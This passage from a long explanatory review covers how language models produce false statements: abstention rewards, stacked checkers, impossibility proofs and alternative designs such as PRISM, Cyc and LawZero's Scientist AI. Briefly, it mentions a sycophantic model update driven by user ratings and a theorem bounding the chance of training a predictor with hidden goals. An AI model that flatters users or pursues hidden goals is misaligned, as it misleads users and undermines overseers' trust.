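where *γ*, between 0 and 1, controls how willing the model is to answer. With *γ* = 0.2, the reward is about 0.28 if *p* is 20% and 0.02 if *p* is 90%. Answering then earns more on average when *p* is above roughly 25%. A second adjustment lowers the reward when the model abstains more often than expected across a batch of questions, and raises it when the model abstains less.

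The table gives results for agents that began with the worked examples. The column for wrong answers is calculated from the others.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% |
| Adjusted, *γ* = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| Adjusted, *γ* = 0.5 | 48.4% | 21.0% | 30.6% |

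With *γ* = 0.2, the agent avoided about seven wrong answers for every right answer it lost. With the fixed reward of 0.2, it avoided only two or three. The two methods were closer at more cautious settings. Zhang and colleagues tested only one small model, so larger ones may behave differently.

### Agents that search, draft and check

A research agent drafts and checks text as well as searching. To write a biography of Tolley, it might run several searches, write a draft, and compare each claim with its source. If the source does not support a claim, the agent might search again or delete the claim.

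Evidence about the separate steps comes mainly from simpler systems. Prasad and colleagues built one that corrects its drafts without searching. In that system, monitoring and correction contributed much more than training. Search would probably change that balance, since an agent with sources can correct errors about facts the model doesn't know.

When a model is trained with a checker, such as the one behind the binary retrieval-augmented reward, the errors that remain will tend to be ones the checker misses, as with probes used as a reward. Running the same checker on the finished agent's answers will therefore help less than its original accuracy suggests.

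### An illustrative example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions from memory and gets 600 right and 400 wrong. All the figures in this example are invented.

- **Retrieval** corrects 240 of the wrong answers but spoils 40 of the right ones because of bad or misread pages.
- **Abstention** removes half of the remaining 200 wrong answers and 5% of the 800 right ones.
- **A final checker** rejects 80% of the wrong answers it sees and 5% of the right ones.

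| After this stage | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 600 | 400 | 0 | 40% |
| Retrieval | 800 | 200 | 0 | 20% |
| Abstention | 760 | 100 | 140 | 12% |
| Checker, independent errors | 722 | 20 | 258 | 2.7% |
| Checker, overlapping errors | 722 | 40 | 238 | 5.2% |

The fourth row is based on the assumption that the checker catches errors left after abstention as well as it catches any others. But the model abstains when it is unsure, so the remaining errors are ones it makes confidently. A checker trained on similar text may accept the same misconceptions, and one that reads the same misprinted page will find the same wrong date.

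For the last row, suppose that the checker would still catch 160 of the 200 errors left after retrieval, or 80%, and that the model makes the other 40 confidently, so abstention removes none of them. Abstention removes 100 of the 160 errors that the checker would have caught, and the checker catches the remaining 60. The 40 confident errors reach users, twice as many wrong answers as before.

Neither method has become less accurate when tested alone on the 200 errors. If abstention had instead removed all 40 errors that the checker misses, no wrong answers would have remained. The two detection rates therefore allow for anywhere from 0 to 40 wrong answers, and only a test of the whole system can show the actual number. Tan and colleagues found that models often repeat different mistakes, so a checker built on a different model should reduce the overlap.

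Search can have the same problem. A search engine might find the right page for 90% of all questions but for far fewer of the obscure ones, where the model most needs help.

### What the methods cost

Most of the work in reinforcement learning happens before release, while search and voting add work to every question. The table gives examples from the studies that measured this work.

| Method | Extra work per question | Preparation | Right answers lost |
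|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' abstention reward, *γ* = 0.2 | None beyond the searches | 5,000 worked examples, 5,000 training questions and a larger model as judge | 2.3 per 100 questions |
| Search | Several queries and more text to read | A search engine or document collection | Some, when pages mislead the model |
| Vote over 40 chains of thought | About 40 times as much text | No labels | None from abstaining |
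| Semantic entropy | About ten answers and comparisons between them | No labels | Depends on the threshold |
| Obeso and colleagues' probe, used to stop answers | Very little | About 25,000 labelled answers | About half, for a meaningful reduction in errors |

Models in the FACTS suite averaged 3.2 to 4.7 searches per question. If searching and reading the results took two seconds each time, consecutive searches would add about six to nine seconds per question. More searches did not mean better answers. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score with an average of 3.4 searches, while Grok 4 Fast searched the most and got 67.3% right.

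The abstention reward needs an extra run through the training questions to estimate *p* for each one. Zhang and colleagues consider this worthwhile, but they warn that abstention may affect some users more than others. Models tend to know less about minority cultures and subjects documented in less widely used languages, so an agent that abstains when its chance of success is low could give far fewer answers to people who ask about those subjects.

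## Is there a deeper gap in how these models are built?

Language models have no separate record of facts that a developer can read and correct, and no theory predicts which questions they will get wrong. A fully dependable source of information would not have these gaps. Researchers have also proved that some errors are unavoidable under certain assumptions. But the proofs don't show that errors on ordinary questions must be common, and training, retrieval and outside checks have all reduced errors without closing these gaps.

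### The argument that every remedy inherits the fault

The case for a deeper gap has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to likely text, whether or not the text is true.
2. Reinforcement learning changes which answers the model gives, but not what it knows.
3. When a system retrieves documents, the same fallible model reads them.
4. When a model explains or reviews its answer, the same fallible model writes the explanation or review.
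5. Each remedy therefore inherits the fault it was meant to fix.

Suppose a model has learned from a misprint that Agnes Tolley was born on 14 May 1871, when the correct date is 14 March. Reinforcement learning could make the model state the May date less confidently without teaching it the right one. A search could find the right date, but the model might still give the one it had learned. If a user asked for an explanation, the model could write a plausible justification for the wrong date.

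Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, makes a similar case in his lecture slides *What's Wrong with Large Language Models* (2024). He argues that RLHF reduces harmful output but seriously damages calibration. Retrieval reduces hallucination, but what the model learned in training can interfere with its use of the documents. He cites a 2023 evaluation of four search assistants in which 48.5% of the generated sentences lacked full support from the retrieved documents. To make answers more consistent, developers can have a solver look for the most coherent set of beliefs, as in maieutic prompting, or ask the model to criticise its own output. In Dietterich's view, neither method addresses the cause of the inconsistency.

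### Three things that might be missing

Critics who agree that language models lack something often disagree about what it is. Dietterich thinks it is a store of facts. He calls language models "probabilistic models of knowledge bases" rather than knowledge bases. His example is a small database of four business executives, three in California and one in Oregon. Karen Lynch, who works in Rhode Island, is not in it. Looking up where she works returns "unknown", but a statistical model of the same database answers California with a probability of 75% and Oregon with 25%.

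A developer can correct the database by adding a row for Lynch, but a language model's facts are spread across its weights, which makes them hard to update or trace to a source. Retrieval only partly changes this. People can inspect the documents the model searches, but the model can still ignore or misread what it finds.

Other critics think these models lack a grasp of meaning. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can reply in place of one of them. Then a bear threatens the other person, who asks how to use some sticks in self-defence. The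 octopus can't give useful advice because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything in the world.

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, to mean speech produced without regard for whether it is true. They object to the term "hallucination" because it suggests that a model tries to perceive the world and sometimes misperceives it. On their account, the same process produces both true and false answers, and truth plays no part in it.

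Early evidence for this view appears in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, in which Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and is now dead. They also cite the linguist Allyson Ettinger's finding that BERT, a Google model from 2018, completed both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with "bird". These models are far older than those in use now, so the examples are weak evidence about current systems.

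Bommasani and colleagues concluded in 2021 that doubts about whether future models could understand language might be premature, especially for models trained on images and other data as well as text. That question is hard to settle by experiment, but reliability doesn't depend entirely on the answer. A pocket calculator is very reliable without understanding anything, and people misremember birthdays even though they understand what a birthday is. The objection by Hicks and his co-authors is easier to connect with reliability. A reward that penalises false answers makes training depend on truth, so the practical question is whether the model stays truthful on questions the reward never covered.

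A third complaint is that no theory predicts when a language model will fail. Bommasani and colleagues, who had just coined the term "foundation models", conceded that researchers lacked a clear understanding of how these models work and when they fail. Standard learning theory covers programs trained and tested on the same task, but developers train a foundation model on one task, predicting text, and then adapt it to many others.

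Marcus and Davis argue that the word "foundation" is misleading. They quote the computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik, who told a Stanford workshop, "These models are castles in the air." Programmers can build a web browser on an operating system because the operating system stores and retrieves files with almost perfect reliability, but the failures of language models seemed to Marcus and Davis erratic and unsystematic.

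This complaint has held up better than the grape juice example. Partial theories now exist, such as one linking the singleton rate to a base model's errors on arbitrary facts. METR's curves also predict how often a model will succeed on tasks of a given length. But these predictions are about averages and don't identify which answer will be wrong. The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested had also made little progress at recognising their own failures.

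Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for many years, still holds that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because predicting text does not teach a system how the physical world works. He has also argued that errors accumulate as a model writes, as they do over an agent's steps. If each token has a 0.1% chance of taking the answer off course, and the model never recovers, a 1,000-token answer will be correct 37% of the time.

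LeCun's arithmetic is right, but its assumptions fit current models poorly. Reasoning models often correct their own mistakes. Written reasoning removed most of DeepSeek V3.2's errors on Hu and colleagues' questions about scientists, whereas longer reasoning would make answers worse if errors simply accumulated. LeCun's argument fits conversations better, since models there tend to build on their own early mistakes. His broader claim about human-level intelligence could be true even if language models became dependable for looking up facts.

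### A proof that every model makes errors

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives the best-known proof that no language model can avoid error completely. The proof adapts the diagonal argument that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

An endless table could have a row for each model and a column for each possible question. The table below shows the first three rows and columns, with invented answers.

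| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 2 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **1** | 9 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 7 | **5** |
| Truth | 5 | 2 | 6 |

The proof defines the true answer to each question so that it differs from the answer on the diagonal. Model 0 is then wrong on question 0, model 1 on question 1, and so on, so every model makes at least one error. With a small change, every model makes infinitely many errors. The true answer to each question must now differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. The answer to question 2, for example, can't be 2, 9 or 5, which are the answers from models 0, 1 and 2. Model 0 is now wrong on every question, model 1 from question 1 onwards, and model 2 from question 2 onwards.

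The list can include every existing language model at every stage of its training, so the proof still holds for larger models and more training data. It also covers a model that checks its own work, because the model and its checks together count as another model on the list.

However, the proof defines the correct answers specifically to contradict the models' answers. It doesn't draw on birthdays, court cases or anything else people ask about, and it doesn't show how often a model would be wrong about them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not explain errors on problems within a model's computing ability, which include most everyday questions.

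They do name some real tasks that current models must fail. One is to list every string of a given length made from two letters. Each extra letter in the strings doubles the list, which has more than a million entries at 20 letters. Any system with limited time, including a person, will fail once the strings are long enough.

The proof's definitions limit it in two more ways. It covers models that learn only from examples of questions and answers, so Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem for individual models does not apply to systems that draw on an external database. The proof also applies only if the model answers at least one question from outside its training data, however many others it declines. Xu and colleagues can then define the truth so that this answer is wrong.

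### Undecidable questions and limited memory

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* adds a proof based on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs. Suppose a language model gave wrong answers about only 1,000 programs. Someone could write the 1,000 correct answers in a table, consult the table first and use the model for everything else. The table and the model together would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same reasoning works for any finite number of errors, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

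This proof requires a yes-or-no answer for every program. A model that could reply "I can't tell" would not have to state anything false. The theorem also does not mean that a model will misjudge an ordinary loop in a user's code, since it is often easy to see whether a particular loop ends.

Another proof in the paper shows that a model of fixed size can't store an unlimited number of facts that follow no pattern, so it must lose or distort some of them. This limit is closer to everyday experience, but losing a fact leads to a false statement only if the model answers anyway.

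The paper's own proof that every model makes infinitely many errors contains a mistake. The proof is supposed to return to each model in the list infinitely many times, but its formula for choosing the model, *k* mod (*k* + 1), always equals *k*. Each model therefore comes up only once, so the proof guarantees only one error per model. The conclusion still holds because the proof by Xu and colleagues does not depend on this formula.

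A more serious problem is the paper's claim that language models' failures scale with their capability. The theorems show only that some failures remain at any size. On AA-Omniscience, the top-scoring model now gives far fewer wrong answers than the leader did in late 2025.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument but deny that it matters in practice. An infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the 20th makes infinitely many errors, but users see an error only about once in a million questions.

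Suzuki and colleagues prove that training can push the probability of an error below any chosen level, as long as there is enough training data and its answers are correct. The program in their proof memorises questions and answers. It repeats the stored answer when it recognises a question and otherwise returns an empty reply. With enough examples, almost every question that users ask will already be in its memory.

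The amount of data needed is enormous. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters, and the program may have to see nearly all of them. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can do much better in the worst case without making assumptions about language. Their theorem therefore implies that if a real model makes too many errors, the cause is its data, its training method or the computation required, because the diagonal argument alone can't account for them. It doesn't imply that real models will reach a negligible error rate.

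The probability of an error is an average over the questions users normally ask, so even a low probability offers little protection against someone who searches for questions the model gets wrong. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that whether rare errors are acceptable may depend on the application.

### Can a model avoid errors and still cover everything?

In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) study a model that sees only valid statements and must learn to generate new ones. The model is consistent if it eventually generates only valid statements, and it has breadth if it can eventually generate every valid statement it has not yet seen. They prove that, for most collections of possible languages, no model that writes one token at a time can achieve both.

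Suppose Tolley numbered her plant specimens 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and either used every number or skipped exactly one. A model sees the numbers of real specimens in random order and has to produce the numbers of other real specimens. If 4,812 has not appeared so far, the model can't tell whether Tolley skipped it or it has not come up yet.

If the model can produce any number it hasn't seen, it will sometimes produce the skipped one. If it avoids 4,812, it may leave out a real specimen. If it produces ever larger numbers, it will eventually pass the skipped number and make no more mistakes, but it will leave out many valid numbers. No single strategy achieves both consistency and breadth for every way Tolley might have numbered her plants.

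The general proof works by contradiction. A model with both properties would generate exactly the valid statements, and anyone could test whether a given statement was among those it can generate. That would be enough to identify the language the examples came from. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had already proved that, for most interesting collections of languages, examples of valid statements are not enough to identify the language.

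The result is more hopeful if the model is also given invalid statements, marked as invalid. It can then achieve both properties for any collection of languages that could appear in a numbered list, even an endless one. In the example, the model could use every number until it learned which one Tolley had skipped. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback in post-training plays this role, since it can mark a model's false statements as wrong.

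Breadth in this sense is also far more than a user needs, because a model lacks it if there is even one valid statement it cannot produce. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports a result by Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei on partial coverage. For any collection of languages that can be put in a numbered list, an algorithm can cover at least half of the valid statements while making only finitely many errors. Half is the best possible guarantee, because the algorithm may not repeat the examples it receives, and these can make up the other half. Wide coverage is therefore still possible, even though the trade-off rules out complete coverage without errors.

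Neither result guarantees anything about a real model, because both describe what happens after an unlimited number of examples, and "finitely many errors" could mean ten or ten billion.

Panigrahi and colleagues come closer to proving that a high error rate can be unavoidable. They study collections of languages too large to fit in any numbered list. For every error rate above zero, they construct a collection for which that rate is the lowest achievable. In one extreme case, an opponent who chooses the examples can prevent the algorithm from ever producing a correct statement. Nobody has shown whether the facts people ask about have this structure, but Suzuki and colleagues warn against assuming that real language belongs to a collection that fits in a list.

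Their paper also warns that repetition can make error rates misleadingly low. A model that repeats one true sentence 99 times and adds one false sentence has an error rate of 1%, but half of its different statements are false.

### Which premises hold up?

Pretraining rewards likely text whether or not it is true, but it still leaves a model with some usable information about truth. The argument for a deeper gap fails because it depends on there being none. A model can better predict a sentence about Einstein's birthday if it has stored the date, and Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get such frequently mentioned facts wrong. Probes can also detect many false statements from a model's activations, though they may mainly detect recall and so miss a widely copied misprint.

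Kalai and colleagues also reject the idea that predicting one word at a time is the problem, since people produce one word at a time too. Their analysis applies to any method that fits a model to the distribution of text. Their argument defends word-by-word generation but supports the critics' point about what pretraining rewards.

The premise that reinforcement learning doesn't change what a model knows is roughly right about individual facts. In Wei, Yang and colleagues' experiments, a penalty for wrong answers removed most of a small model's errors but added no right answers. That is still a large improvement for someone who relies on the model's answers. The premise is too strong as stated, though, because marking an answer wrong provides information that the pretraining text may not contain. Kalavasis and colleagues' result on invalid examples shows how much difference such information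 can make.

Dietterich's complaint that RLHF damages calibration applies to a particular choice of reward. When Damani and colleagues rewarded models for stating confidence that matched their accuracy, calibration improved. But the gain was largest on the kind of question used in training, which supports the critics' suspicion that this remedy works best on the kinds of task it rewards.

The model that reads the retrieved documents is also fallible, but a model can be much better at reading than at recalling. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, made almost no errors on Hu and colleagues' questions once it had the scientists' profiles. Reading long or technical sources is harder, and even the best system on HalluHard often failed with web search, so this fallibility is a serious limit on current systems.

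The premise about explanations applies to text that a model writes about its own answer, not to a calculator, a program that tests code or a checker built on a different model. In a planning example from Dietterich's slides, researchers connected GPT-4 to a separate program that checked each plan and reported errors back to the model. Results improved greatly on 50 problems that GPT-4 had previously failed, although its weights had not changed and Dietterich's account of what such models lack applied to it as much as before.

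That example counts against the conclusion that every remedy inherits the fault. A system built on a fallible model can still make errors, but it can make them less often than the model alone. The conclusion is strongest where the model and its checker make the same mistake.

### Have the critics been overtaken?

Many of the published failures that Queen and Zou retested have faded without a change to the models' basic design. Marcus and Davis wrote in 2021 that foundation models had no natural way to use databases and were bad at arithmetic, so even converting Indian rupees to Danish kroner was a problem. In 2024, Dietterich listed systems that had learned to call search engines and calculators.

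Critics reply that developers fix particular examples, but the underlying weakness reappears elsewhere. Marcus and Davis mainly complained that large models can do almost anything well enough for a demonstration but very little reliably. Some recent evidence supports them, as leading models from 2026 still made mistakes on everyday choices like the car wash example.

Marcus has since gone further, saying in an interview with Hoffmann, *Not on the Best Path*, that language models have reached a "point of diminishing returns". That is hard to reconcile with the best AA-Omniscience scores, which rose sharply in less than a year. But a single test of factual recall can't settle the matter, and consistency across repeated runs has improved much more slowly.

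Another reply to the critics is that people are unreliable too. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who bluff in exams, and add that people later learn the value of admitting doubt outside school. Newspapers, courts and hospitals depend on people who make mistakes, and they manage this with editors, appeals and second opinions. Language models can be used with similar checks.

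The comparison has limits. Colleagues learn which subjects a person is weak in, and a person can lose a job or a licence for a serious mistake. Ten doctors in a hospital also have different weaknesses, so a second opinion is useful. It is much less useful among ten medical applications that run on one language model, because they may all make the same mistake.

### "Never perfect" and "not dependable enough"

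The theorems support the claim that no language model can answer every possible question correctly. This is also true of people and every other computer program. Whether a model is dependable enough for a particular job is a separate question that depends on how often it is wrong, how much harm an error does and whether anyone would notice.

Suppose a system gives a false answer once in every 1,000 questions. Someone who asks it ten questions a day about local history will get a false answer about every 100 days, which may be acceptable. A service that answers 10 million questions a day will give 10,000 false answers, and if even a few of those are about drug doses, the same error rate may be far too high.

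Xu and colleagues conclude from their theorem that a language model can't make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids such as a knowledge base, programmed restrictions or human control. The advice is sensible, but the theorem is a poor reason for it, because an unavoidable error could be too rare to matter or could concern a question that never comes up in the job. A better reason is that very low error rates are hard to demonstrate.

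If a system makes no errors on *n* randomly chosen questions, its true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a developer would have to check about 30,000 test answers and find no errors. Many of the tests of language models described so far used a few hundred or a few thousand questions.

Such a test is also valid only for the kind of question it sampled. Engineers can predict how a bridge will behave under a load that nobody has tried, because they have a theory of how materials bend and break. No comparable theory exists for language models, so developers have to test a model again on each new subject.

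## Would a different kind of model be more reliable?

A different kind of model might be more reliable, but no published test seems to show one stating fewer falsehoods than a leading conventional model with web search. Some alternatives trace predictions to training text, and others reason from curated facts or estimate the probability that a claim is true. Formal proof checking gives near-certainty, but only for statements that someone can express precisely in mathematics or code.

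### Consulting stored text at every step

A nearest-neighbour language model keeps its training text and consults it for each prediction. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues described the method in *Generalization through Memorization* (2019). For every position in the text, their software stores the model's activations and the token that came next. To predict a new token, it finds the stored positions with the most similar activations and lets their next tokens vote, with closer matches counting for more. It then blends the vote with the model's own prediction:

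P(token) = *λ* × P(from neighbours) + (1 − *λ*) × P(from model)

Suppose the text so far is "Agnes Tolley was born on 14". The model assigns "March" a probability of 20%, but the neighbours include her biography and assign "March" 90%. With *λ* = 0.25, the blended probability is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 20% = 37.5%. As with other retrieval systems, developers can correct the stored text without retraining the model.

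On about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, the method lowered perplexity from 18.7 to 15.8. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. But Wang, Song and colleagues reported in *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) that most tokens became slightly harder to predict. The average improved because a minority became much easier, and the text the model wrote was no better.

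DeepMind's RETRO (2021) splits text into short chunks and retrieves similar passages for each one from a store of 2 trillion tokens. Extra layers inside the model process these passages. Unlike most retrieval-augmented systems, RETRO learned to use retrieved passages during pretraining. It predicted text about as well as GPT-3 with 25 times fewer parameters. Users can inspect the retrieved passages, but this doesn't show which of them, if any, determined a particular word.

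### Teaching a model to cite its training text

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues tried to make a model name its source from memory. They attached an identifier to every training document, then fine-tuned the model on examples of answers followed by the identifier of a supporting document. In tests on synthetic data, a model of about a billion parameters learned to cite the right documents with little loss in its ability to predict text, but only when it was trained on varied versions of the documents.

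The model still predicts the citation, so it can get an identifier wrong just as it can a date. But software can look up the cited document and check it, which is easier than searching the whole training collection for support.

### Predictions built from prototypes

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, build the link to training text into the prediction itself. Their design, called PRISM, has a bank of up to 16,384 prototypes, each a learned list of numbers that represents a group of similar contexts in the training text. It makes a prediction in four steps:

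1. An ordinary language model processes the text and produces its final activations.
2. PRISM compares these with every prototype and keeps the closest matches, 32 of them in the largest models.
3. Each selected prototype raises or lowers the score of every possible next token.
4. PRISM adds these contributions to a residual, which covers whatever the prototypes did not capture, and converts the total scores into probabilities.

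Training also pulls prototypes towards real contexts, so a developer can look up the passages behind each one. The next table shows invented contributions for the month of Tolley's birth.

| Contribution to the score | March | May |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype for months in dates | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Prototype for Victorian biographies | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Residual | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Total | 3.2 | 3.7 |

If these are the only candidates, the model gives May a probability of about 62%. The prototypes alone favour March, so the error comes from the part of the prediction that isn't linked to any training passages.

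Even a prototype with clear passages may identify a type of sentence rather than the source of a fact. One real prototype responds to contexts where a year should come next, such as a sentence about the Great Depression lasting until America entered the Second World War. Its highest-scoring token is 1945, followed by 1941, the correct year. The prototype explains why the model wrote a wartime year, but something else must account for the choice of 1941 over 1945.

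The largest PRISM models have 1.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Ley and colleagues compared PRISM with conventional models trained on the same 10 billion tokens. The scores are averages over seven tests of common sense, school science and reading.

| Parameters | Training text | Conventional | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | FineWeb-Edu | 44.2% | 42.9% |
| 350 million | FineWeb-Edu | 46.2% | 44.9% |
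| 760 million | FineWeb-Edu | 47.4% | 45.2% |
| 1.6 billion | FineWeb-Edu | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| 1.6 billion | Nemotron | 49.7% | 47.3% |

The model that tied at 1.6 billion parameters used a later, stronger configuration than the smaller ones, so the tie does not show that PRISM's disadvantage disappears with size. On the Nemotron text, PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to match the conventional model's result with 10 billion. Its direct computing overhead is low: at the largest size, PRISM added 1.7% more parameters and trained at 97% of the normal speed.

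The accuracy of its attribution is much less certain. Ley and colleagues tested it on a 124-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, using five query contexts. Their rankings of training passages by estimated influence overlapped substantially with those from EK-FAC, an established but slow method. A faster version of their method kept about 80% of the top-ranked passages and ran 470 times as fast as EK-FAC. But they do not assume that EK-FAC's rankings are correct. A more direct check would be to remove the highest-ranked passages, retrain the model and see whether its answer changed.

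Prototypes can also help to correct answers. Ley and colleagues trained a small program to adjust the weights of active prototypes. The 1.6-billion-parameter model originally said that an incandescent bulb produces more white light than an LED. After the program weakened a prototype for colours and strengthened others for electricity and heat, the model correctly answered "heat". On four sets of multiple-choice questions, such adjustments raised average accuracy from 40.6% to 43.3%. The program learned the adjustments separately for each test, so the gain does not show that a user could correct unfamiliar errors in the same way.

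### Human-readable concepts in a larger model

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs applied a related idea to Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The company also took part in the PRISM research. Steerling learns by filling in masked words rather than only predicting the next one. Before it chooses a word, its computation passes through a layer that represents named concepts and a channel for information those concepts do not cover.

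Training this layer required concept labels for over a trillion tokens. The company extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into about 33,000 concepts and trained another model to label the rest. Steerling can relate an output to words in the prompt, to concepts and to similar training text, though that text isn't necessarily where the model learned the claim.

Steerling scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That gap reflects both the concept layer and the smaller amount of training. In more closely matched experiments on smaller models, Madsen and colleagues found that the concept layer lowered performance slightly, and that this loss did not grow with scale while the concepts became easier to interpret. The company made these measurements itself, and they cover capability and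 interpretability rather than how often the model states falsehoods. If Steerling gave Tolley's birthday as 14 May, a developer might find the misprinted page more quickly, but the answer would still be wrong.

### A separate store of knowledge

Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984, stores knowledge as logical statements and rules. A program called an inference engine derives conclusions from them and can list every step and the origin of each statement it used. If Cyc held the rules that a person has only one date of birth and can write letters only while alive, it could reject a second date of birth for Tolley or a letter from her dated after her death.

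In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and Marcus acknowledge a trade-off in systems that reason with formal logic. A logic expressive enough for anything people can say in English makes a general inference engine far too slow, while a simple logic leaves out much of the meaning. Cyc uses many specialised reasoning programs to get around this. Lenat and Marcus propose, but do not test, combining Cyc with a language model. The model could suggest new knowledge for Cyc and translate between English and logic, and Cyc could check the model's claims.

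Building the store of knowledge is the main difficulty. Commonly quoted estimates put Cyc at about 30 million statements and 2,000 person-years of work, or roughly 60 statements per person per working day. Many everyday rules have exceptions, and a new fact can conflict with old ones. Using a language model for the translating speeds up the work, but the model's mistakes can enter the store.

A narrower store is easier to maintain. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2024), Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues at Google connected the company's Gemma models to Data Commons, a collection of public statistics. In one version, the model writes a query next to each number it generates, and software fetches the official figure. The fetched figures were correct about 58% of the time, compared with 5% to 17% for the model's own numbers. But about three-quarters of the queries returned no usable data, because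 Data Commons did not cover the subject or because the model had written the wrong query. Data Commons would not help a model write a biography of Tolley unless someone had added her to it.

### Estimating the truth behind what people write

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a system that estimates whether claims are true instead of imitating how people write. He calls it Scientist AI and founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail.

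Its training data would record most text as evidence of what someone said. If a local history page wrongly gave Tolley's birthday as 14 May, the data would record "the local history page states that Tolley was born on 14 May", which is true. The system would treat "Tolley was born on 14 May" as a separate claim of unknown truth and estimate its probability from all the evidence.

For example, suppose a biographical dictionary gives 14 March, while the local history page and five other websites give 14 May. Suppose also that the two dates are equally likely beforehand and that an independent source is right 90% of the time. Each independent source then multiplies the odds in favour of its date by nine.

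| Treatment of the seven pages | Probability of 14 May |
|---|---|
| Imitate the pages in proportion to their number | 86% |
| Treat all seven as independent evidence | 99.998% |
| Recognise that five websites copied the local page | 50% |

Bayesian reasoning makes the error worse if the system misses the copying. In the design described in LawZero's *The Scientist AI*, a component called the Explainer would suggest possible explanations, such as that the websites share a source, and a neutral Predictor would check them by estimating how probable each one is. If the Predictor assigned copying a 90% probability after processing the pages, the probability of 14 May would be 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 99.998%, or about 55%.

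Training would never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. This rules out signals such as the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI added before the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The Predictor could still predict that a user would dislike an answer, but training would not reward it for changing the answer to please them.

### What LawZero has shown so far

The proposal depends on converting ordinary text into separate records of what people said and what is true. Bengio and colleagues specify what the conversion must achieve but do not provide a finished method. A mistake in the conversion could teach the system a false claim as an established fact.

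They also have to explain how the system would learn to judge truth in subjects where nearly all the evidence consists of people's claims. They propose that whenever someone asserts X, the system should consider "X is true" as a possible explanation for the assertion. One fact can explain many separate reports, so they expect training to favour factual explanations over imitation. They have not proved this and present it as an assumption to test.

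The accuracy results are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as computing power grows without limit. In that limit, the Predictor almost never states high confidence when an ideal reasoner with the same data and starting assumptions would be unsure. The ideal reasoner can still be wrong. For example, it would also favour 14 May if the misprinted page were the only surviving record of Tolley.

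The main safety theorem in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concerns hidden goals. According to the theorem, the chance of training a dangerous Predictor is no greater than the share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, multiplied by the most that training can increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could raise it a thousandfold, the chance would be at most one in a million. Nobody has measured either number for a real system. The paper states that the argument does not by itself cover one-off honest mistakes, which include most of the errors users of today's models encounter.

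LawZero seems not to have published results from a trained Scientist AI, so it is unknown how much capability the design sacrifices. Money and computing power are becoming less of an obstacle. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and evaluate core components. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports government funding of 300 million Canadian dollars. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, an enthusiastic article from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a system that monitors other AI systems.

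*Against All Likelihood* (2026) also argues that training on likely text is the wrong route to truth, but it proposes a different criterion, invariance, meaning that a true claim should hold up across contexts and perspectives. The paper sketches a procedure in which a language model answers from several perspectives and the system keeps what the answers have in common. The procedure can run on an existing model but, like voting, it would keep a misconception common to every perspective. The paper acknowledges the objection that a model with enough data would see every context anyway, and replies that the world keeps producing new ones.

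### Near-certainty from formal proof

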